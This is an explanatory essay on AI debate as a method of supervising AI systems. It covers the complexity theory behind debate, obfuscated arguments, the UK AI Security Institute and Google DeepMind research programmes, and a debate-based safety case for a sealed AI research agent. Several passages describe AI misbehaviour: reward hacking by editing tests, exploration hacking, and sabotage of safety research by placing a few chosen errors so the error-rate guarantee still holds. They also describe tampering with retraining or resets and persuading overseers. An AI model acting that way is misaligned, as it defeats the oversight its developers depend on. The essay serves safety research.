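# The theory-first strategy for AI debate at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind

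## Background: AI debate, its first theorem and the obstacle that stopped it

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides which of them won, and training rewards the winner. Developers could also use debate to check a trained system's answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the proposal along with a theorem from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The theorem shows that, in a mathematical model of debate, a judge of modest ability who watches two perfect players can settle questions that the judge could neither solve nor check alone. It assumes that the players have unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory of debate has tried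 to remove that assumption.

### Why supervision becomes difficult

Developers shape AI models largely through feedback: the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programs can do the scoring when the task is to find a number, pass a set of software tests or write a formal proof. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count such automatic scores among the main drivers of recent progress. Their example of a task that can't be scored this way is a research project in the quantitative social sciences, carried out by an AI agent. The brief is open-ended, many decisions have several defensible answers, and some requirements go unstated, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Scoring the project therefore takes judgement,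 and even an expert would struggle to judge all of it at once. Bad scores can also teach models to behave badly. In slightly misconfigured coding environments, models have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and some of those models then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

Length alone makes a text hard to evaluate, even when every sentence is readable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting contracts and laws, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. A lawyer would have to read a whole draft carefully to score it properly, and training needs a great many scored drafts.

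Mathematics offers a recent example of the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers, produced largely by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one senior mathematician tried to read the paper on a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Mathematicians have a way around this for many of the proofs because OpenAI also released them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each inference, but no equivalent exists for contracts or research plans.

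Scalable oversight means any method of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions that differ in emphasis. The first, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is about making effective use of limited human oversight. The second, from Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 definition fits the contract, which a lawyer could check given enough hours, and the 2022 definition fits a proof that experts cannot follow. The same paper reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate among the common approaches and warns that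 these might not scale to superhuman systems.

Supervision also matters when somebody has to decide whether to use the system at all. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, developers commonly prepare a safety case before such a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer typically writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides. The document has to state its scope (which system, in what use) and an objective, such as a maximum yearly probability of disaster, and then argue from evidence that the system meets the objective. A list of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case, because it doesn't show whether they worked.

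### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version of the game, both debaters see a question and each chooses an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum: whatever one side gains the other loses, so neither gains by helping the other to mislead. Training would use self-play, in which copies of a model repeatedly play each other and learn from the results, as Go programs did to become superhuman.

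*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a large and complicated change to a piece of software. Alice, the system that wrote the code, claims that it works. Bob, the system that reviews it, replies that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and gets the right value. Bob picks out one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and denies that the library behaves as Alice assumed. She cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the production machines run a different version from the one documented. The judge then looks up the installed version and names the winner, having read almost none of the code.

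The judge can learn something about the whole change from a version number only because Bob chose the route that led to it. Bob could attack anything, so if he is good at finding faults, he will have attacked the worst one he knew of. The full argument for or against trusting the code is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one branch of it. Irving and colleagues compare this with watching Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was sound but can count the score at the end, and the result of one game between strong players is evidence about the earlier moves.

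All of this depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper treats whether the claim is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. Theorists can use mathematics to find rules of play, and assumptions about the players, under which the claim holds.

### The judge as an algorithm and human opinion as an oracle

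A proof about debate has to represent the human as a mathematical object, usually a judgement oracle. The oracle is a function O: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} that takes any question, coded as a string of n bits, and returns yes or no in a single step. It is a black box, meaning that the model does not specify how it reaches its answers.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the complexity theory of debate, uses the example of a researcher who gives an AI system a plan for pooling the published studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Parts of the plan are routine statistics, but one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgement, so the system has to query the oracle about each study. In practice, it would predict an expert's answer. Checking every prediction with a real expert would take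 about as much work as doing the review by hand.

The judge of the debate is a separate algorithm in the model. It reads the transcript, may query the oracle, and outputs 1 to judge the claim true or 0 to judge it false. Only the judge's queries use up real people's time. Theorists require the judge to be efficient, meaning that it runs in polynomial time. Its number of steps may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube, but not exponentially. With exponential growth, each extra bit of input can double the work, which soon becomes more than any computer can do.

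Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Completeness means that an honest Alice can win when the claim is true, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that a dishonest Alice cannot win when the claim is false, provided that Bob plays honestly. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define these properties using a threshold c above one half and a threshold s below it. When the claim is true, the judge must output 1 with probability at least c with an honest Alice against every possible Bob. When it is false, the judge must output 1 with probability at most s with an honest Bob against every possible Alice. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error. "True" here means true according to the oracle, so neither property helps if people are consistently wrong about the question.

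The black box is also the reason the scheme needs two debaters. Complexity theorists proved in the early 1990s that a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince an efficient checker of the answer to very hard problems, if the checker asks the right random questions. Those proofs require the computation to be written out in full. The 2023 paper points out that the main theorems of this kind are false when the computation includes calls to a black box. Competition between two provers restores the judge's ability to check the answers.

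### The theorem of 2018

Irving and colleagues used a simpler model in which one polynomial-time algorithm, H, represents the human judge. They asked which questions this judge could settle as the debate grew longer.

Without debate, the judge H answers questions alone and can handle the class P, the problems an efficient algorithm can solve. If Alice can make one statement x before H decides, H can handle NP, the class of questions where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. One example is whether a large number has a factor between 1,000 and a million. Finding a factor may take a long time, but once Alice names one, H can check it with a single division. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that some statement x makes H accept q.

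If Bob can then give a reply, y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, which means Alice has a statement that survives every reply. This is a stronger kind of fact, and the judge could not verify it alone because there are far too many possible replies to try. But a perfect Bob would have played any reply that worked, so his failure proves that none does. Each further exchange adds another "there exists" and another "for all", and this alternation gives debate its power. In chess, similarly, White has a forced win if there is a move such that for every answer there is a move, and so on to mate.

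The theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves the problem in a debate whose number of moves grows polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it can run for exponentially many steps. PSPACE contains all of NP, and theorists believe it is far larger. It includes finding perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on its length, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps if a description of the process at any one moment stays small. The proof takes two lines, because textbooks already showed that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating moves with an efficient referee at the end, and this referee can serve as the judge.

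The paper's best illustration is counting prime numbers, shown here with small numbers. There are 18 primes up to 64, but Alice claims there are 19. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each part. She claims 11 primes up to 32, which is correct, and 8 from 33 to 64, where there are really 7. Bob challenges the second count, so she splits that range again, claiming 4 primes from 33 to 48, which is correct, and 4 from 49 to 64, which is one too many. Bob keeps challenging the half with the extra prime, from 49–56 to 49–52 to 51–52, and finally to 51 itself, which Alice must now claim is prime. The judge, who until now has only checked that Alice's counts add up, divides 51 by 3 and finds that it isn't prime, so Bob wins.

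If Alice had said 18 and split it truthfully, her claim would have been correct for every range Bob could have chosen. Doubling the range requires only one more challenge, so 100 challenges would cover all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, about a million trillion trillion.

The theorem lets the mathematician choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a real debate has to rely on human judges. "AI safety via debate" (2018) says that its complexity results are only analogies and that trainable systems should not be expected to reach all of PSPACE. It takes the theorem as a sign that the limits might lie in the models and our ability to train them, rather than in the quality of human supervision.

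### Debaters without limits

Bob caught Alice because he knew the true prime counts, which told him at every turn which half held the false prime. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is about 8 when n is 6 but about 2⁵⁰⁰ when n is 1,000. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge's work stays small, but the honest debater's may be exponential. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues named this as the main limit on the original framework.

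This idealisation removes what makes lying attractive, although idealisations like it are normal in theory and often harmless. Bob has unlimited computing power in the model, so he can find any flaw that Alice plants. For real systems, finding a flaw may take much more computation than planting it. The only experiment in the 2018 paper could not have shown this difference, because its debates had so few moves that a search program could play close to perfectly. Two search programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, taking turns to reveal six pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% on pixels chosen in debate.

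Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano extended the theorem to a still larger class of problems under the same assumption, but they had hoped a weaker one would be enough. A trained model might represent a problem compactly and unpack only the disputed parts for the judge, without ever working through the exponentially long version. By 2020 they thought this was too optimistic. They concluded in *Debate update* that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what that debater is able to verify. With polynomial-time debaters, the class of problems the judge can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use randomness.

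### Obfuscated arguments

They changed their minds because they kept encountering obfuscated arguments in debates between people. An obfuscated argument is a false argument that is easy to produce and has a flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, even though both may know that the conclusion is wrong.

Their simplest example comes from factoring, given here in the version from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, with about 600 digits. Fast tests can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors, so Alice and Bob both know that it is not. Suppose also that neither has the computing power to find the factors. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and N into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of N. The argument is valid, because N would be prime if all 1,000 claims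 about the ranges were true. At most two of those claims are false.

Bob has to choose which range to examine. If he could reliably pick the right one in every round, he could factor N. Since he can't, he has to guess, with at most two chances in 1,000 of being right, and if he guesses correctly he has to guess again within the smaller range. If he guesses wrong, he has challenged a true claim, which will hold up however far the debate pursues it, and the judge rules for Alice. She doesn't need to know where the factors are. This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 theorem because Bob has unlimited computing power there, so he can factor N, choose a range about which Alice's claim is false, and win.

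Bob can try to counter with a proof that the fast test is reliable and point out that N fails it. Alice answers that the proof must contain a mistake, though she cannot say where. Bob made the same complaint about her argument. The judge is left with two long arguments in which almost every step that anyone examines is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the outcome as a draw that the dishonest side can force. Whether the rules score it as a draw or as a loss for Bob, training on such games gives a model little incentive to be honest.

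Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool anyone for long. A judge could learn that proofs about primality tests are manageable and that factoring is not, and would then treat Bob's failure to find a flaw as stronger evidence than Alice's. They worried more about the physics questions they were studying, where they could build obfuscated arguments with nothing visible to distinguish them from honest ones. Their method takes little skill. A debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered so many false premises that the false answer follows easily from them.

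In Barnes and Christiano's analysis, an argument can still be trusted if a random search through its steps would find any flaw. This can happen when the argument is short relative to the available computing power, or when it is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Later protocols have made progress by restricting debate to roughly these kinds of argument. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is short or robust enough.

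## What the two teams chose to work on, and their reasons

After Barnes and Christiano's 2020 analysis, anyone who wanted to make debate work had to find rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can still win. Three researchers at Google DeepMind took up this problem in 2023. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, moved to the UK AI Security Institute soon afterwards, which made the work a project of both organisations. "Theory-first" describes their joint papers and, with some qualification, the institute's alignment team, but not Google DeepMind as a whole, where most of the recent effort on debate has gone into experiments.

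### The joint papers

Irving had co-written the original debate proposal at OpenAI and later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. In 2023 he, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras wrote the paper on doubly-efficient debate, which tried to replace the all-powerful debaters of 2018 with ones whose work stays within practical limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They were motivated by the idea from complexity theory that verifying a solution is easier than finding one, and they hoped to use this to produce a training signal accurate enough for superhuman systems.

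Irving had changed jobs by then, leaving DeepMind in December 2023 and starting at the institute in April 2024, according to *Reflections on AISI*. He thought of the move as giving up technical safety research to advise policymakers, because he believed the research he cared about needed an AI company's models and computers, a view he has since called "a bad take".

When Irving arrived, the institute was mostly testing models and their safeguards. In *Why I joined AISI*, he describes spending most of his own time on safety cases for loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. That work probably led him back to debate, which he had helped to invent. A safety case for a very capable system needs some reason to believe what the system tells people, and debate might provide one.

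The three authors kept working together across the two employers. Their next protocol was prover-estimator debate, in which one AI splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. The institute's team described it as work in progress in May 2025, and Google DeepMind's safety team counts the published version among its own results. The effort was small, and Irving worked on it part-time. He writes that by the end of his two years at the institute, he spent about a fifth of his technical advising time on alignment and the rest on most of the institute's other research teams.

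### The agenda of May 2025

The Alignment Team at UK AISI published the fullest statement of the strategy, a research agenda, in May 2025. The team judged that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). So it proposed to take a promising alignment method, sketch the safety case a developer would need to rely on it, and turn each unsupported step into a research problem. The team used debate as its worked example, and its sketch rests on four claims about training and deployment.

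The team chose to aim for honesty. A superintelligent system that deceives its operators can hide whatever else is wrong with it, so honesty, at least on some subjects, is probably necessary for safety. Operators could also ask an honest system whether a proposed plan might hurt anyone, or have it work on the rest of alignment without worrying that it would sabotage the research. The team thought honesty would be easier to work on than other goals, because researchers can define it fairly precisely and sometimes check it.

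However, debate rewards correct answers, which isn't quite the same as rewarding honesty, because an honest system can be wrong. The team acknowledged this and listed a formal definition of honesty among its open problems. Such a definition might be useful, since a protocol that only had to secure honesty could perhaps rely on weaker assumptions than one that has to secure correctness.

The other distinctive choice was to aim for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and model capacity. In learning theory, the mathematics of learning from data, such a proof usually shows that for any error rate ε above zero, there is some amount of resources beyond which the trained system succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

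UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute-wide document published a day earlier, gives a slightly different definition. There the proof assumes that training has converged, meaning that it has settled into a stable state, so researchers have less to prove but need more evidence from experiments that training did converge. This is more realistic, since nobody has a general proof that training a large neural network converges to the best possible play.

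The team planned three kinds of experiment alongside its theoretical work. In "sandwiching", a person works with a model to try to match the performance of someone more expert, who can tell whether the oversight method led to the right answers. The team worried that alignment methods might work unusually well on tasks that people can oversee this easily. In a "model organism" experiment, one group deliberately trains bad goals into a model, and another applies the alignment method without knowing what the first group did. The researchers judge the method by how much of the bad behaviour remains.

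The remaining kind of experiment depends on a theorem. Suppose a proof shows that a debate protocol works on problems of any difficulty, provided that small errors in the subclaims do not change the conclusion. Researchers can test that condition on arguments that people understand, and the proof then extends the result to arguments they don't understand. The agenda was theory-first in the sense that experimenters needed the proof to know which facts about today's models matter for later ones.

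The institute may also have favored theory for a practical reason. It trains no frontier models of its own, and proofs don't require full-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) or complete access to the internals of the best models. Irving thinks research that does require either of these goes most smoothly inside an AI company.

### Grants for outside researchers

To find people who could fill the gaps, the institute launched a grant programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million, according to the UK government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The advisory board includes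 Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded the theory of interactive proofs, on which debate theory builds.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. The 60 funded projects share £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

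Much of this money went to subjects other than debate. The institute picked out three projects to illustrate the range, none of them about the complexity theory of debate. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training algorithm whose outcomes should be easier to predict. The closest to debate is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, which has one component propose hypotheses and another check them. The programme's list of suggested questions leaned heavily towards debate because it reflected what the institute's teams and their collaborators had happened to work on so far, and UK AISI warned applicants not to read it as a ranking.

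In February the government said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. But by August applications were closed, according to the programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Resolution, and who is left at the institute

In June 2026 Irving and several colleagues announced a nonprofit research organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Two of the other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's Alignment Team, and Pfau had co-written the debate safety case sketch. Four more came from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, to alignment. More researchers from the institute and Timaeus joined them. Irving said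 he left the institute because his partner wanted to be back in the United States, and he remains an adviser to the institute, so his departure is at most weak evidence about how well the work was going.

Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then gave it $160 million. Resolution describes the grant as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The base alone is roughly three times what the Alignment Project had to give away.

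In a 2026 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Irving listed six initial areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas (the stable characters that models seem to acquire in training), agent foundations and philosophy. Debate, which falls mainly under scalable oversight and complexity theory, is only part of the planned work. The founders want to pursue several approaches because they do not think any one of them is likely to succeed.

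It is unclear whether anyone at the institute still proves theorems about debate. According to UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice from mid-2026, its Red Team has an Alignment sub-team that tests frontier models for deception, sabotage of research and attempts to copy themselves out of the developer's control. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, written for applicants to a research training programme, likewise describes a team that stress-tests models before release. This is experimental study of existing systems, which the 2025 agenda described as too weak on its own. In October 2026 UK AISI still listed alignment as part of its mission, along with a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, but neither establishes that the debate programme survived the departures.

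### Google DeepMind's part

Google DeepMind's researchers have described debate rather differently. In August 2024 the company's safety team listed scalable oversight among several subteams, including one for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the team's overall plan. Brown-Cohen is one of the paper's 23 core contributors, which suggests how small a part the debate theorists play in the team's work.

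Shah and Farquhar (2026) give the most direct account in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. Their Amplified Oversight team works on scalable oversight. It spends most of its effort, and a growing share, on experiments with various forms of debate, which it has not yet published. The only theoretical result Shah and Farquhar list for the team is prover-estimator debate.

The team's other published work is also experimental or about training methods. In one study, people checked whether an AI's factual claims were true. Evidence gathered by a second AI helped them a lot, but when they also saw the second AI's reasoning and confidence, they sometimes trusted it too much and became less accurate. Another project developed a training method that removes the incentive to cheat over several steps, even when the overseer would not notice it.

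The wider safety group at Google DeepMind has been moving away from long-range theory. Rohin Shah, who leads the group, and Farquhar write that it used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence and to avoid problems specific to Gemini, the company's current family of models. It now also works directly with the Gemini teams and tries to get more of its research into production. Shah told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that implementing safety work inside a frontier company was harder than figuring out what work to do. Irving would probably disagree, since he thinks nobody yet knows which methods will work.

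Google DeepMind's contribution to the theory-first strategy therefore consists of papers by a few researchers in a mainly experimental programme. Outsiders cannot yet compare the theoretical and experimental work, because only the theorems are public. The company has put most of its oversight team onto debate experiments, so it evidently takes debate seriously, but it doesn't seem to think that the proofs have to come first.

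### Evidence that may stop at human level

Irving's main argument for theory is that experiments on today's models give limited evidence about more capable ones. People can still check most of what today's models do, so the good behaviour developers observe comes from a setting in which supervision works. He expects this to change, perhaps suddenly, as systems pass human level. "None of the data you have is on that distribution," he told 80,000 Hours. He and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

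Irving's distrust comes partly from training models himself. Around 2022 his team at DeepMind built Sparrow, a chatbot that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but wrote vile racist poems. The team could see the problem and change the data or the algorithm, but if nobody can judge a model's output, nobody will know that there is anything to fix.

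Irving makes the same point with Go. A program that trains only against a weak opponent learns bad habits, because it gets as much reward for exploiting the opponent's mistakes as for playing good moves. During the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that later beat the world's best players, one version looked superhuman when it played copies of itself, then lost badly to a person. The developers found and fixed the fault. Developers tend to notice failures of ability like this one, because a weak system is of little use. Irving imagines that developers of superintelligence fail one time in five at making the system capable and one time in five at making it safe. A failure of capability would waste a generation of models, but the developers might not get another attempt after a failure of safety.

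Irving has a more concrete reason for starting with theory in the case of debate. Human debaters can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points, but the models he has seen lose accuracy after a couple of turns. Experiments on two-turn debates may therefore reveal little about the debates that matter, which are long enough to settle questions beyond human reach. A theorist can study a debate of any length between players of any strength. Irving calls this one way of "buying the future". The others are to experiment on the most advanced models available, as the companies do, or to design a small experiment that reproduces an obstacle expected later.

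I would not want to rest too much on the short debates.

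## How a theorem about debate would enter a safety case

A developer deciding whether to run a new system needs an argument about that system in the setting where it will be used. A theorem about debate concerns a game between idealised players, so someone has to show how it applies to the real system. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving tried to do this in their debate safety case sketch of May 2025. They wrote out the argument a developer might one day make, noting what evidence each step would need and what could undermine it. They left the evidence for a step blank where they had none to propose. Most earlier sketches were arguments that a system was too weak to do serious harm, or that safeguards would contain it. Theirs was the first detailed attempt to argue that a system able to do such harm would not do so of its own accord, and the first to use theory about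 training as its central evidence.

### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research, including safety research. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question that might take a person one or two weeks to answer, and the agent spends about 12 hours on it, using the computers there however it likes. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. Another copy of the model discusses research plans with the developers but cannot run code. That copy would need a similar safety case, covering dangers such as persuasion and blackmail. The company asks only technical questions, because people are expected to judge these with less bias than questions about values.

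The agent could fake data, run a misleading experiment or put a false claim in the paper. If the paper were about the safety of the next model, the company might trust a dangerous one. The institute has since tested existing models for this kind of behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, sometimes under threat of replacement, while testers look for sabotage of safety research. Such tests depend on testers recognising sabotage, which may not be possible with a superhuman researcher.

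Buhl and colleagues propose training the agent through debate, so that giving true answers is its best strategy, and continuing that training during deployment. The developer would then have to defend four claims: that the agent has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well implies being mostly honest (meaning that it gives correct answers), that honesty does not decline in deployment, and that the setting tolerates some errors. If the first three claims hold, at most a share ε of the agent's actions are wrong, and the fourth claim is that this error rate is tolerable.

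### Learning to play well

Playing well means being close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could raise its expected reward by switching to any other strategy. Training might instead settle at a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help either debater but a large one would.

A theorem can show that a suitable equilibrium exists for models with realistic computing power. This matters because the 2018 theorem assumed players with unlimited computing power, which no amount of training can produce. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, and they ask that the debater who checks an argument need at most polynomially more computing power than the debater who makes it.

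The existence of an equilibrium doesn't mean that training will find it. Developers can see whether rewards have levelled off and outputs look roughly sensible, which is evidence that training has settled somewhere, but the evidence that it has settled in the right place is much weaker. "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" cites a result that a computer can efficiently solve certain games small enough to write out as a table, but notes that debate is not such a game. Training might also be slow because it could take a very large tree of arguments to convert a hunch that a model has formed from many examples into deductive steps. And the model might deliberately avoid trying some behaviours so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. The paper leaves open how to rule this out.

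An asymptotic guarantee limits the error rate to ε only if training had enough resources. A developer has one model that trained for a finite time. The theorem may not specify how much training is enough, or it may depend on quantities that nobody can measure in a large neural network. The safety case therefore needs other evidence that this model meets the theorem's conditions.

Buhl and colleagues still think this is easier than looking for bad motives directly, because "scheming" is hard to define, let alone detect. If the reward is trustworthy, the developer only has to show that the agent isn't getting much less of it than it could, and the developer can at least measure reward.

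### From good play to true answers

Nobody can check all of a superhuman researcher's answers against the truth, so the safety case compares them with an imaginary computation called M. M would follow every branch of argument and counterargument to its end and put each end point to a simulated human judge. If every claim had ten subclaims and the tree were eight levels deep, M would consult the judge 100 million times, whereas a debate follows only one path of eight steps.

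The developer then has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that those answers are mostly true. A theorem can establish the first claim. The main obstacle is obfuscated arguments. M would expose the flaw in such an argument by expanding every branch, but debaters with limited computing power might never find it. The sketch relies on a proof that the chosen protocol overcomes this obstacle.

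Mathematics alone can't settle whether M's answers are true, because that depends on people and on the subject under debate. An experienced researcher might rightly feel that an experiment is a waste of time but have no argument that would convince a judge. A worse problem is that a debater could make a false conclusion appear to follow by using a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense in the next. A judge who sees each subclaim separately would approve both. Prover-estimator debate does not penalise such inconsistency, though some other protocols do.

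M also needs judges who make few systematic errors, and a model that simulates those judges faithfully. Developers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they can check verdicts against known answers, but good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to research planning. Lastly, M has to be stable, so that small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion. The paper leaves the evidence for this blank. It adds that a lack of stability would reduce usefulness more than safety, since prover-estimator debate returns no answer to an unstable question.

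In the comments on the forum version of Buhl and colleagues' sketch, one critic asked why anyone should expect such an enormous structure to produce true answers. The critic's worry was that the answer at the top might be crazy even if the judges at the end points were sensible. This seems to me the right question, because a proof that debate reproduces M is only as useful as M. If M is wrong about a subject, a successful protocol will reach the same wrong answers with much less work.

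### Training that continues during deployment

An agent that was honest in training may stop being honest after deployment, either because the work is unfamiliar or because it behaved well only while in training. The company therefore keeps running debates on the agent's answers and actions, and retrains it on the results every k steps. The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

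The mathematics behind this comes from *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021). Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the delay before retraining and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than ρk√T. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million raises √T from 100 to 1,000, so the limit on the total loss grows tenfold while the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The agent may do badly for a while whenever its work changes, before it adapts.

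Mathematicians can prove limits of this kind for the standard training algorithm when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them if training can find an aligned model about as easily as a misaligned one, but this has not been proved. The developer would also need to show that updates are frequent enough and reach every copy of the model.

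Debate isn't a perfect training signal either, so Buhl and colleagues add another term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of answers that are wrong even when both debaters play well. This part of the loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and more training can't remove it because debate would keep rewarding the same mistakes. The limit is also useless if a single decision can be disastrous, so they confine the argument to low-stakes settings, where only many bad decisions together can do serious damage.

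### What an error rate of 0.1% allows

If the developer has established an error rate of at most 0.1% and the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, up to ten actions can be wrong on average. Suppose that falsifying a safety result requires three particular errors: choosing unsuitable test data, misreporting one measurement and leaving out the check that would have revealed the problem.

If errors occur at random, each of these actions has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong, and the chance that all three go wrong is one in a billion. The ten errors will almost certainly occur in other actions, and most will do little harm.

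Now suppose that the agent chooses where to make its errors. It acts correctly 9,997 times and wrongly at the three points that matter. Its error rate is 0.03%, well within the guarantee, and the sabotage succeeds if the judges miss those three errors. The guarantee holds in both cases because it limits only how many errors the agent makes, not where it makes them.

| What the sabotage requires | Errors fall at random | The agent chooses its errors |
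|---|---|---|
| One particular wrong action | 0.1% chance per run | Succeeds every time |
| Three particular wrong actions | One in a billion per run | Succeeds every time |
| Any 50 wrong actions | Less than one in a billion billion per run | Impossible if no run can contain more than ten errors; possible in one run out of five if ten is only the average |

The last row needs explanation. An agent that makes 50 errors in every fifth run and none in the others averages ten per run, so the developer needs a limit that holds within each run, not just on average. The developer also needs to stop separate runs from contributing to the same plan, which is why the datacentre is reset. The authors acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because the same model is reasoning in each.

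Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and try to show that the number of bad actions needed for sabotage, which they call Z, is more than the agent has available. A theorem about debate may help to limit the errors, but it can't give a value for Z, which depends on the datacentre, the checks on the agent's research paper and what the company does with it. Experts would have to estimate Z by working through the ways the agent could do harm. The sketch does this only in outline, and only for false research papers, leaving aside malicious code and escape from the datacentre. Replying to a sceptical comment, Buhl agreed that this was the weakest part of the argument. She was especially concerned that the agent could undermine the set-up by persuading people to change it or by tampering with its own retraining.

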